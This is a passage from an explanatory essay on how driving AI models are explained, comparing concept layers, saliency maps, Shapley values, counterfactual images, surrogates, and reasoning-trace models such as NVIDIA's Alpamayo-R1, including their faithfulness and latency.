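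The first penalty is poorly suited to driving. It replaces the representation of an absent concept with one typical of its presence, then punishes any change in the output. But a good planner should change its output when "close to cyclist" is switched on. CCW-Net also stores each concept as a list of numbers whose length indicates presence and whose direction indicates how the concept appears in context. This lets the model represent details such as the wobbling child, but it also lets through more of the information that Almudévar and colleagues want to restrict. The driving test used a simple racing simulator with three concepts, "left", "right" and "straight", which nearly name the action itself and so do little to explain it.

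Another family of models explains by example. Prototype-wrapper networks, from earlier work by Kenny, decide by comparing the current situation with a few stored ones, so the explanation is a picture of a similar case. The examples need no labels, so none can be wrong, but the viewer must guess which feature of the picture affected the decision. In the first version, people chose the examples by hand. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects them automatically, and participants in its study, also set in a racing simulator, liked these examples nearly as much as the hand-picked ones.

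Some recent planners display explanations that have no effect on their decisions. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner trained with penalties for breaking six driving rules, such as those on collisions, lane boundaries and speed limits. On the hardest scenarios of nuPlan, a simulation benchmark based on recorded city driving, its collision score rose from 86.95 to 92.10 out of 100, while its progress score fell from 92.65 to 90.07. Beside each trajectory, the system displays how strongly each rule "presses" on it, a figure that estimates how much a small change to the path would reduce the violation. However, the researchers trained the part that produces these figures after freezing the planner, and it does not alter the trajectory. The figures are useful, but the planner could have arrived at the same path without weighing the rules at all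 while driving.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes both its training text and its training trajectories from one rule-based planner, whose reasons produce its actions. A network trained on these pairs may still learn the text and the trajectories separately.

The full version of the design requires a developer to choose the concepts in advance, label millions of scenes and replace the last stage of a planner that already works. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) avoid the labelling by searching frozen driving models for concepts the models have already formed, then naming them.

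## The case for explaining a trained model afterwards

Motzkus and Bernhard worked on two driving models, GTRS and iPAD, which score a set of candidate trajectories and follow the best one. They left both models' weights alone and trained a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the numbers that each model computes just before the scoring. The autoencoder approximates that list of numbers, x, as

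x ≈ D z

Each column of D is a fixed pattern, and z gives the strength of each pattern in the current scene. Only a limited number of entries in z can be nonzero (64 of 256 in one version), which tends to make each pattern stand for one recognisable thing. The researchers named patterns by looking at the scenes in which they were strongest. One was strongest in scenes with yellow road markings at left turns, and several were strongest in scenes with a car in front.

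The search turned up some oddities. Removing the rear camera's image from iPAD's input changed none of the patterns, so that camera seems to contribute nothing to the driving. In GTRS, a "car ahead" pattern influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because cars queue at lights. Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three GTRS patterns that appeared harmful. The overall benchmark score rose from 0.496 to 0.593 (the model without the autoencoder scored 0.524), but the score for making progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The altered model kept to the road better and drove more cautiously, so how much of an improvement this is depends on how much one values progress.

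The main attraction of post-hoc explanation is that it doesn't require retraining the driving model. A developer can pick the model that drives best and explain it later, and as Zablocki and colleagues point out, this doesn't reduce its predictive performance. An engineer can also run several methods on the same frozen model and the same scene, and check a doubtful result from one against another. A carmaker that buys a planner can examine it without persuading the supplier to redesign it. After a crash, people need an explanation of the model that was driving, even if they would have preferred a different design.

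Which explanation methods a buyer can use depends on their access to the model. Computing gradients requires the weights, but Shapley values and surrogate models, both described below, require only running the model on chosen inputs, so they work even on a planner whose supplier keeps the weights secret.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an image according to its estimated influence on the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If F is the output, say a braking score, and x is the image, the map is

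E(x) = ∂F/∂x

which measures how much F would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This can go badly wrong when the output levels off. Suppose the braking score equals a cyclist's apparent size until the size reaches 1, and stays at 1 from then on. For a cyclist of size 2 the gradient is zero, although the cyclist is the only reason for braking.

Integrated gradients, a later method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank baseline x̄ to the real image:

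E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂F( x̄ + α(x − x̄) )/∂x dα

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the size, 2, gives the cyclist a value of 1, which is the entire braking score. Another variant, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps, which makes the result less speckled.

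Engineers at the chip company NVIDIA took a route without gradients. Their early steering network, PilotNet, passes a camera image through five convolutional layers and then three further layers that output a steering command. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, described a way to see which pixels mattered, fast enough to run in the car while it drove. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that show where some visual pattern occurs. The method works as follows:

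1. Average the feature maps within each layer, so that one map per layer remains.
2. Enlarge the deepest map, which is coarse, to the size of the map before it.
3. Multiply the two maps point by point.
4. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until it reaches the size of the camera image.

If the deepest map has 0.8 over a cyclist and 0.1 over a shadow, and the layer before it has 0.5 at the edges of both, the products are 0.40 and 0.05. The early layer supplies the sharp outline and the late layer removes the shadow. Written as a formula, the value of a pixel X is

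φ(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_{e∈P} a_e

where γ(X) is the pixel's brightness, c is a constant, P runs over the paths from that pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the a_e are the activations along each path.

On PilotNet, the maps highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars. Where a road had no painted lines, they highlighted parked cars or the grass verge. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network ... Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) then tested whether these regions controlled the steering. They widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, shifted only those regions sideways and ran the network again. Over 200 images, the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole picture. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

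The shift test matters more than the maps, because the maps are computed only from layers up to the last convolutional one. They leave out PilotNet's final three layers, which turn the visual features into a steering command. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would therefore produce identical maps even if they steered in opposite directions. The shift test ties the highlighted regions to the steering, but only as broad areas, because it adds 30 pixels of padding.

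### Sharing out a braking score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a driving model, the members are the inputs, such as the objects in view, and the winnings are the output. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the objects in the set S are present, and let n be the number of objects. The share of object i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

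summed over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the difference that i makes when it joins the set. The first weights these differences so that φ_i is the average over all the orders in which the objects could arrive.

In an invented example, a vehicle's braking score is 1 on an empty road, 3 with only a cyclist, 2 with only a parked van, and 7 with both, because the cyclist may swing out to pass the van. Adding the cyclist first raises the score by 3 − 1 = 2, and adding it after the van raises the score by 7 − 2 = 5. The cyclist's Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The van adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 2.5. The two values sum to 6, the rise in score from the empty road to the full scene.

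Simpler measures don't add up in this way:

| Method | Cyclist | Van | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the object to an empty road | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Take the object out of the full scene | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) uses the first of these. It has a driving system plan a trajectory through an empty scene, then through the same scene with one object added, and takes the difference between the two trajectories as that object's relevance. The comparison is quick and easy to understand, but it would miss most of the danger in the toy scene, which exists only when the van and the cyclist are both present.

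Shapley values capture such combinations but take far more computation. Twenty objects form over a million sets, and an exact calculation must run the model on each. The usual software, SHAP, therefore samples a limited number of sets, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

Computing a Shapley value also requires deciding what it means for an input to be absent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle at a junction that reads a road sign with an arrow and a distance. To hide the arrow, the calculation averages over the situations in which that distance normally occurs. For the policy in the example, either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the turn, so the two receive equal credit. They would receive equal credit even if the network ignored the distance, because the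 distance reveals the arrow. A Shapley value computed this way measures how informative an input is about the decision, and an input can be informative without causing the decision.

### Altering the scene until the decision flips

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest meaningful change to the input that would have changed the decision. For a refused loan it might be "earn $500 more a month and pay your credit card bills on time for three months". To find one, a program searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

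L( f(x′), y′ ) + λ · d( x, x′ )

Here f is the model and y′ is the decision the questioner wants to see. L measures how far the model's output is from y′, d measures how much the input has changed, and λ sets the relative weight of the two.

Counterfactual explanations work on a loan form, which has only a few meaningful entries. On a camera image, the smallest change that alters the model's decision is usually a pattern of pixel changes too faint for anyone to see. Researchers call such patterns adversarial examples and normally treat them as attacks. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. A change counts as an explanation only if it means something to a person.

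The French research group Valeo.ai therefore searches through realistic pictures instead of pixels. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, use an image generator that draws a street scene from a layout and a set of style codes z for its regions. The search alters only the codes:

L( f(G(z)), y′ ) + λ · d( z₀, z )

where G is the generator and z₀ holds the codes of the original scene. The layout stays fixed, so a traffic light can turn green but a van cannot move. A user can also confine the changes to one kind of region, such as the traffic lights. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, lifted the restriction on layout by giving the generator a separate code and position for each object. If a model rejects a move into the left lane, OCTET can draw the scene in which the model would accept it, and a user can ask for an answer that involves only the yellow car.

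*Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces VOCCE, a newer method that also edits objects or their parts one at a time. It is designed to avoid altering the rest of the picture, which would obscure what changed the decision.

These images have limits that better image generation will not remove. Several different changes can flip the same decision, and Zablocki and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations may contradict one another. An edit can also produce an implausible traffic scene. If the light turns red, the pedestrians should start to cross and the other cars should stop, but a program that edits only the light leaves them unchanged. Finally, the driving model in the STEEX experiments was a classifier that decided between stopping and moving forward, which is very different from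 a planner that outputs a trajectory several seconds long.

*D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving agent's decisions by altering the log of experiences it learned from instead of the scene. Some of these experiences are bad, and the method starts from cases in which the trained agent reaches its goal but a version that learned without the bad experiences, or without their penalties, fails. It finds the latest decision on which the two versions differ within the two seconds before the failure. It then searches for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal changes the trained agent's choice. An engineer thus gets an answer such as "it braked here because of these earlier mishaps". However, testing each candidate group requires replaying the whole training log, which a buyer of the model would not normally have.

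### Fitting a simpler model to the policy

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. An engineer records many states s and the decisions π(s) that the driving policy made in them, then fits something readable, such as a decision tree. A very small tree might read "if the gap is under 20 metres and closing faster than 3 metres a second, brake; otherwise keep going". The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of the n recorded states in which the surrogate g agrees with the policy:

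fidelity = (1/n) · Σ_s [ 1 if g(s) = π(s), otherwise 0 ]

In 2021, Zablocki and colleagues knew of no attempt to translate a whole neural driving model into a readable one. By 2024, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review of 84 publications by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, described several surrogate models for parts of the driving task. One group fitted a decision tree to a route-planning agent and found in a user study that the tree explained the agent better than text did. Another used SHAP to identify the important inputs to a car-following policy, then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on those inputs. A third trained a random forest to predict an object detector's score from facts about the surroundings, and used Shapley values to find which facts affected the score most.

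A decision tree needs meaningful inputs such as gaps and speeds, so it works better as a surrogate for a planner than for a network that works directly on pixels. A high fidelity score can also be misleading. If a policy brakes hard in 50 of 10,000 recorded states, a tree that never brakes hard can agree with it 99.5% of the time and still be wrong in every emergency. Local surrogates such as LIME are meant to avoid this by approximating the model only near the input in question, so they don't explain its behavior elsewhere.

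### Sentences about a finished decision

Passengers are unlikely to read decision trees, so some systems produce a sentence instead. A text generator receives the camera images o and the command u that the controller has already chosen, and writes a reason one word at a time. Training minimises

− Σ_k log p( w_k | w_1 … w_{k−1}, o, u )

which is small when the generator gives a high probability to each word w_k that a human annotator wrote for the same clip. No term in this formula refers to the controller's internal state.

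Two controllers might brake at the same moment in the same scene, one because of a cyclist and the other because of a van's brake lights. The generator receives identical inputs from both, so it writes the same sentence for both, perhaps "The car slows for the cyclist". That sentence is true only of the first controller, which is why such sentences are rationalizations. Better training data would make them more plausible, but they would still be rationalizations. They can offer what Kuznietsov and colleagues call justifiability, which means that someone can explain why an output was good without explaining how the system computed it. The similar ratings in Kim and colleagues' comparison suggest that the difference between these two kinds of explanation is hard to notice from outside.

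### Maps that survive scrambled weights

Saliency maps have faced the most damaging test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made maps for trained image classifiers, then replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. This erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

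Scrambling the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight the last convolutional layer's feature maps. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced practically the same map however many layers the researchers scrambled. Integrated gradients fell in between. The pattern of positive and negative values in its map broke up almost as soon as the researchers scrambled the top layers, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph. The method multiplies the gradient by the image itself, so the bird's outline shows through even when the gradient is noise.

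In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced them to memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The researchers compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. VisualBackProp would fail the first part of the scrambling test because randomising PilotNet's last three layers cannot change its map.

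Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images had biased the result. When a picture contains one digit on a black background, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, so the two maps can look alike even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks with a known correct answer. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. This shows that the method is not always a mere edge detector. It gives less reassurance about saliency maps in general, because Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the scrambling test may be too weak to tell good methods from bad.

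Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test, but *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites work in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving policy never used.

A stricter check, similar to Kim and Canny's causal filtering, removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the output drops. *Smaller is Better* (2025) applied this kind of check to networks that classify traffic signs and found that pruning, the removal of weights that contribute little, made the maps more faithful. Maps of normally trained networks did consistently worse, and the paper concludes that engineers cannot rely on post-hoc explanations of such networks. This is a problem for the whole approach, because its main attraction is that developers can leave the model as it is. But according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the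 results of removal tests depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the model's predicted answer or the correct one.

Different methods also give different answers for the same decision. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that SHAP can be inconsistent with other attribution methods, and Zablocki and colleagues add that it is often unclear which of several maps is right. Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the braking example, the cyclist scored 2, 5 or 3.5, and each score was a correct answer to a different question. But a heat map is rarely labelled with the question it answers. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their maps are right, because two methods that multiply by the image will both reproduce its outlines.

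### Rudin's argument, and the search for flaws

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against post-hoc explanation in 2019. Rudin argued that an explanation can't match a black-box model everywhere, because it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its users generally can't tell which. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommended models that people can understand directly, and disputed the common belief that these are less accurate. Kuznietsov and colleagues also say that the trade-off between performance and transparency arguably doesn't exist. CW-Net's small loss of performance supports Rudin's side.

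Rudin's argument is strong against surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the whole model. It is weaker against a narrow claim about one decision, such as "With the cyclist removed from this image, the model does not brake." That claim is short, and anyone who can run the model can check it. It leaves out nearly everything about the model, but it isn't an approximation. Rudin's alternative also has a problem, because concept layers can carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent.

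An engineer looking for flaws may need only a partial explanation, because it only has to suggest something to test. Motzkus and Bernhard did not need to understand all of iPAD to suspect that its rear camera was useless. Even an imperfect saliency map can help predict a model's errors. Zablocki and colleagues describe an experiment in which a second network predicted PilotNet's errors better from VisualBackProp maps than from the raw images, especially in adverse conditions.

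The Valeo.ai group tested this use on a classifier that decided whether a car could turn right, in a study reported in *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025). The classifier had a hidden flaw that let obstacles on the left influence its answer as well as those on the right. None of the 20 people who saw only its decisions found the flaw, compared with 65% of the 20 who also saw OCTET's counterfactual images. The second group also correctly predicted 70% of the classifier's decisions on new images, against 52% for the first group, which is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question.

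A later system, GIFT, turns many such images into a general statement about the model. One AI model describes how each altered image differs from the original. A language model then reads all the descriptions and proposes possible explanations, for instance that "dense traffic in left lane" or "wet road" makes the classifier rule out the turn. GIFT tests these guesses by adding each feature to images or removing it, and measuring how often the decision changes. Everyone who saw the resulting explanations found the flaw.

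This last step makes GIFT's sentences different from a text generator's commentary, because a plausible guess that has no effect on the classifier fails the test. However, the method can test only features that a person or language model has proposed and that the editing program can draw. It might never test for a flaw that depended on a slight blur in the lens or on the timing of two frames.

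## The case for a driving model that writes its reasons first

GIFT uses a language model to study a finished driving model, while other developers put a language model inside the vehicle. Their vision-language-action models write a reasoning trace that gives an account of the decision before the car moves.

People can read such a trace without learning what a heat map or a planner's reward means. Developers also don't have to choose the trace's vocabulary in advance, as they do for a concept layer. CW-Net has no unit for a police officer waving traffic through a red light unless someone gave it that concept, but a language model can describe the officer in words it learned from other sources.

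The bolder claim is that a car drives better if its model writes its reasons first. Driving models learn mostly by imitating recordings, which contain few examples of any one rare event. A model trained on text and images from outside driving may still have learned something useful about the event. Language models also tend to solve multi-step problems better when they write out the intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought, because each written step becomes input for the next. In the scene with the cyclist and the parked van, the image doesn't show that the cyclist will swing out, but once the model has written "the cyclist may move left", it can use that in the rest of its computation.

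If writing its reasons first helps a model drive better, developers have a reason to keep the explanation even when nobody reads it. CW-Net's concepts slightly reduce driving quality and heat maps leave it unchanged, but removing a useful reasoning trace would make the car drive worse.

### From answering questions to planning a path

Researchers in this field first used language to question models about a scene. For example, the dataset nuScenes-QA tests whether a model can answer questions about recorded streets. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) points out that the answers in such datasets have no explicit link to what the car does next, so a model learns little about planning from them. GPT-Driver (2023) treated planning as text generation, and DriveVLM (2024) wrote out its perception and predictions before its plan. In 2025, Poutine, a model that combines written reasoning with reinforcement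 learning, won a camera-based driving competition run by the robotaxi company Waymo.

The traces these models learned from were often poor. NVIDIA's researchers found some that recommended caution without naming a manoeuvre, and others that cited sunny weather or wide roads as reasons. Some referred to events later in the clip, which the driver could not have seen yet.

Language also describes motion only indirectly. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026), an NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, gives the example of a rubbish bin and a stalled car, which are described in very different words although a driver has to avoid both in the same way. According to the survey, the main advantage of written reasoning is that people can read it, and the main weakness is that it is only loosely connected to what the car does. NVIDIA tried to tighten that connection with Alpamayo-R1, published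 in November 2025.

### How Alpamayo-R1 turns images into 64 waypoints

The model treats driving as a sequence to complete:

[ images, past motion, w, τ ]

Here w is the reasoning trace and τ is the trajectory. Each item depends on everything before it, so the trajectory can depend on the trace as well as on the images. In the paper's experiments, the images come from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and cover the last two seconds.

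The trajectory consists of 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second. Recorded positions are noisy, so the network predicts an acceleration a and a curvature (how sharply the path bends) for each waypoint, and a simple model of motion converts these into positions. On a straight road, the conversion is

v_next = v + 0.1·a

x_next = x + 0.05·( v + v_next )

A car decelerating at 3 m/s² slows from 13.89 m/s to 13.59 m/s in a tenth of a second and travels 1.37 metres in that time.

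A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason writes the trace. NVIDIA had trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world, including some on driving. It processes images and text as tokens, small units such as a patch of a picture or part of a word, and writes one token at a time. For every token it reads or writes, each layer stores intermediate numbers in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

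A second, smaller network, the action decoder, reads the cache and produces the accelerations and curvatures. It starts with random values and corrects them in ten steps:

a ← a + 0.1·g( a, cache )

Suppose the right acceleration at some waypoint is −3 and the random starting value is +1. A perfectly trained g would output the difference, −4, and ten corrections of −0.4 would bring the value to −3. The researchers train the decoder by mixing a human driver's real controls with random noise and penalising errors in its estimate of the difference between them.

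### Labelling decisions with their causes

The researchers built a dataset of 700,000 video segments, each with a short text they call a chain of causation. A human labeller works as follows:

1. Take a moment about half a second before the car responds to something.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment, and list what could matter, such as a cyclist's position or the colour of a light.
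3. Watch the following six seconds, and choose the driver's first decision from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, with at most one of each.
4. Write a reason for the decision, using the causes listed in step 2 along with any route instruction or traffic rule that applies.

The fixed list excludes advice such as "be careful", and the second step keeps labellers from citing events that hadn't happened yet. Checkers also prefer the nearest cause. If a car stops third in a queue at a red light, the right label is the stopped car ahead, not the light. Models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the data by a similar procedure, and the researchers aimed to have people verify about a tenth. GPT-5 rated these texts more than twice as high for cause and effect as free-form ones, and its judgements matched human ones 92% of the time.

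However, these labels, like the sentences in BDD-X, are onlookers' reconstructions of why the driver acted. A model that imitates them learns which reasons people find appropriate for a manoeuvre.

### Rewarding agreement between reasons and actions

Imitation alone left traces and trajectories that contradicted each other. In one test scene, the trace correctly called for the car to stop at a junction and then accelerate, but the planned trajectory stopped halfway and never moved off again. NVIDIA's researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the better attempts more likely. For each scene, the model produces several pairs of trace and trajectory. Each pair i receives a reward r_i, and training uses its advantage over the group's average reward r̄:

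A_i = r_i − r̄

If three of four attempts earn 1 and the fourth earns 0, the average is 0.75. The first three each have an advantage of 0.25 and become more likely, while the fourth has an advantage of −0.75 and becomes less likely.

The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labelled one. A program translates the trajectory into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and awards 1 if they match the manoeuvre described in the trace and 0 if they don't. The last part penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. The researchers added the parts one after another:

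| Training | Trajectory error | Grade for reasons | Agreement of reasons and actions | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasons and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasons, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows a problem with judging these models by their prose. Rewarding good reasons led to much better grades, but the trajectories matched the text less often than before.

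NVIDIA reports a 37% improvement in consistency, from 0.62 to 0.85. The baseline is the same model before reinforcement learning, and the researchers had trained the model to pass the same kind of check. The check also covers only the manoeuvre. "Slow for the cyclist" and "slow for the van" both agree with a trajectory that slows down, so a trace that gives the wrong cause can still get a full score. Counterfactual tests are needed to determine whether the stated cause had any influence.

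### What the reported gains compare

NVIDIA's researchers ran all the tests themselves, mostly on the company's own recordings. To measure planning accuracy, they had the model propose six trajectories, took the one closest to the human driver's path, and averaged its distance from that path over six seconds. On a set of hard cases, the error was 0.868 metres with written reasons and 0.994 metres when the same model was fine-tuned on the same data to output only trajectories. The difference of about 13 centimetres is the 12% improvement in the paper's summary. In ordinary scenes, the gain was about 5%.

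A third version wrote only the names of manoeuvres before its trajectory, and its error on the hard cases was 0.928 metres. Naming the manoeuvre therefore accounts for about half of the gain, and giving reasons accounts for the other half. The comparison doesn't show whether the reasons help because the model writes them while driving or because it learned from them in training. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training, in which case a finished car could drive without writing its reasons.

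The accuracy test was open-loop. For a closed-loop test, the researchers ran 75 difficult 20-second scenes in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator. The car left the drivable area in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the version that outputs only trajectories. This is the reported 35% reduction, or about eight scenes instead of thirteen. With margins of error of two and three percentage points, the two ranges narrowly avoid overlapping. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene. The simulation could not show how other road users would have reacted to the car, because they followed their recorded paths whatever it did.

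A much smaller model has since weakened the argument that good driving needs written reasons. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a network with 68 million parameters, while Alpamayo 1, the version of Alpamayo-R1 that NVIDIA released, has about 11 billion. KE:SAI's network writes no reasons and learned from about 1,800 hours of driving, compared with NVIDIA's 80,000. It still did better in AlpaSim than both Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. The team concentrated on preventing shortcuts, such as assuming that the car will keep its present speed. The network's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped. Developers evidently have other ways to improve driving, though the result doesn't show that Alpamayo would drive as well without its reasons.

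### Where the trajectory comes from

With a concept layer, the command is r( c( o ) ), so the final stage receives only the concepts. Alpamayo-R1 has a different structure:

τ = r( o, w )

The trace is an additional input, and the images remain available. The decoder can take the cyclist's position from the cached image tokens even if the trace never mentions a cyclist. Other models connect text and action in other ways:

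| Model | Form of the text | What feeds the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| EMMA | Reasons and plan in words | The images and the text so far; the waypoints are themselves text |
| AutoVLA | Reasons, followed by action tokens | The images and the text so far, within one sequence |
| Alpamayo-R1 | A short chain of causation | The cache, which covers images, past motion and trace |
| ORION | Scene description and reasons | A single "planning token" from the language model |
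| DriveVLM with a fast planner | A staged plan in words | A separate planner, which the slower language model guides |

EMMA and AutoVLA generate the trajectory in the same sequence as the words. This makes the connection between the two easy to follow, but each waypoint can still draw on the images directly. Writing the trajectory as tokens is also slow. It took 222 milliseconds when NVIDIA's researchers tried it with Alpamayo-R1, compared with about 9 milliseconds for the model's separate decoder.

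In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can rely on ORION's readable text to explain its trajectory, because only a compressed token reaches the planner. They consider Alpamayo better in this respect because its decoder reads the full internal state behind the text.

A decoder with access to the full state may still not use the part that corresponds to the words. Two engineering studies suggest that text and trajectory draw on that state differently. In one of them, *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) saved time by reusing cached results from earlier camera frames, which left the cache slightly out of date. The text remained good, but the trajectory error rose by about 0.3 metres until they retrained the decoder. They attribute the difference to the text relying mainly on the most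 recent tokens, while the decoder draws on the whole cache.

In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each part of Alpamayo 1.5's language backbone matters for writing the trace and for producing the trajectory. The two rankings largely agreed through layer 21 (of 36, counting from zero) and then diverged. So the two tasks seem to share most of the model's processing of the scene and to separate towards the end. Tang and colleagues warn that when a separate planner or decoder produces the action, a trace that looks like reasoning may be a rationalization.

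### The cost of writing before acting

The main engineering objection is that writing takes time. A model that writes its reasons first delays every command until the text is finished, and a correct braking command can arrive too late. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to go from image to trajectory, just inside the usual target of 100. Writing 40 tokens takes 70 of those milliseconds. The version that outputs only trajectories takes 29 milliseconds in total.

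NVIDIA measured this on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a graphics card for workstations, not cars. The paper doesn't state which size of model NVIDIA timed, but it was probably a small one, because 40 tokens in 70 milliseconds is about 570 tokens a second. On the same kind of card, Li and colleagues measured 56 tokens a second for the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, with a total time of 717 milliseconds.

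Jeon and colleagues timed the released Alpamayo 1 in May 2026 on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. The model took about 4 seconds for one trajectory and 13.33 seconds for six, because it writes a separate trace for each. Another study, *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), found that writing tokens accounted for 78.5% of the released model's running time.

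The distances below are what a car covers at 50 km/h while it waits for one result:

| Model and conditions | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's figure, workstation card | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, workstation card | 717 ms | 10.0 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, same card, after Li and colleagues' changes | 151 ms | 2.1 m |
| Alpamayo 1, desktop computer, one trajectory | about 4 s | 56 m |
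| Alpamayo 1, desktop computer, six trajectories | 13.33 s | 185 m |

Jeon and colleagues don't rule out using the model on the road. Developers often run a slow reasoning model beside a small, fast driving model, so the slow one doesn't have to respond as quickly. But its text may then describe a scene that is several seconds old, and the fast model may already have done something else.

### Faster models and what they leave to read

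The simplest remedy is a shorter trace. Alpamayo 1 wrote 11 to 20 tokens in Jeon and colleagues' tests, although its limit is 256. Each token took about a tenth of a second on their computer, so cutting a 40-token trace to 16 would save over two seconds. Sixteen tokens make roughly a dozen words, enough for a manoeuvre and one or two causes. That is enough to explain that the car is slowing for a cyclist, but leaves little room to add that an oncoming lorry ruled out overtaking.

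Li and colleagues kept the text but generated it faster, with almost no loss to readers. A small draft model proposes eight tokens at once, and the large model checks them and accepts between five and six on average. This cut writing time from 272 to 58 milliseconds and, together with other changes, reduced the total time to 151 milliseconds. The method works because the traces follow a template and the scene largely determines their content. For the same reason, many traces give an engineer little information beyond what is in the camera image.

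Jeon and colleagues had the model write one trace and use it for all six trajectories. Together with a faster decoder, this reduced the time from 13.33 to 4.10 seconds. Prediction error rose only slightly, from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, and the car drove slightly further in simulation before its first failure. But a trace shared by six different trajectories can't explain why the car followed one of them rather than another.

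Some models write out their reasoning only when a scene seems to need it. AdaThinkDrive learned when to reason through reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a similar approach in Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters. An automatically generated summary of that article gives 160 to 190 milliseconds from image to trajectory on DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for cars. Routine driving then leaves no text, which most people won't miss. But the model can also misjudge a scene as routine. If it fails to detect a cyclist, it may not write any reasoning, and investigators will have no written trace of the decision they want to understand.

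A more radical remedy is to let the model reason without words. Tang and colleagues describe OneVL, which replaces the written trace with six internal positions that hold numbers, four for visual information and two for language. On a planning benchmark, it scored 88.84 in 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 in 6.58 seconds for a version that wrote its reasoning out. But nobody can read the six positions, so an engineer who wants to know what they contain needs the post-hoc methods again, with all their difficulties.

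Pruning a model has a less obvious effect on the text. Kim, Son and colleagues removed 39% of Alpamayo 1.5's parameters, choosing parts that mattered little for either the trace or the trajectory. This cut its running time from 1,342 to 978 milliseconds. They tested language ability with LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, on which the full model scored 73.2 and the pruned model 68.8.

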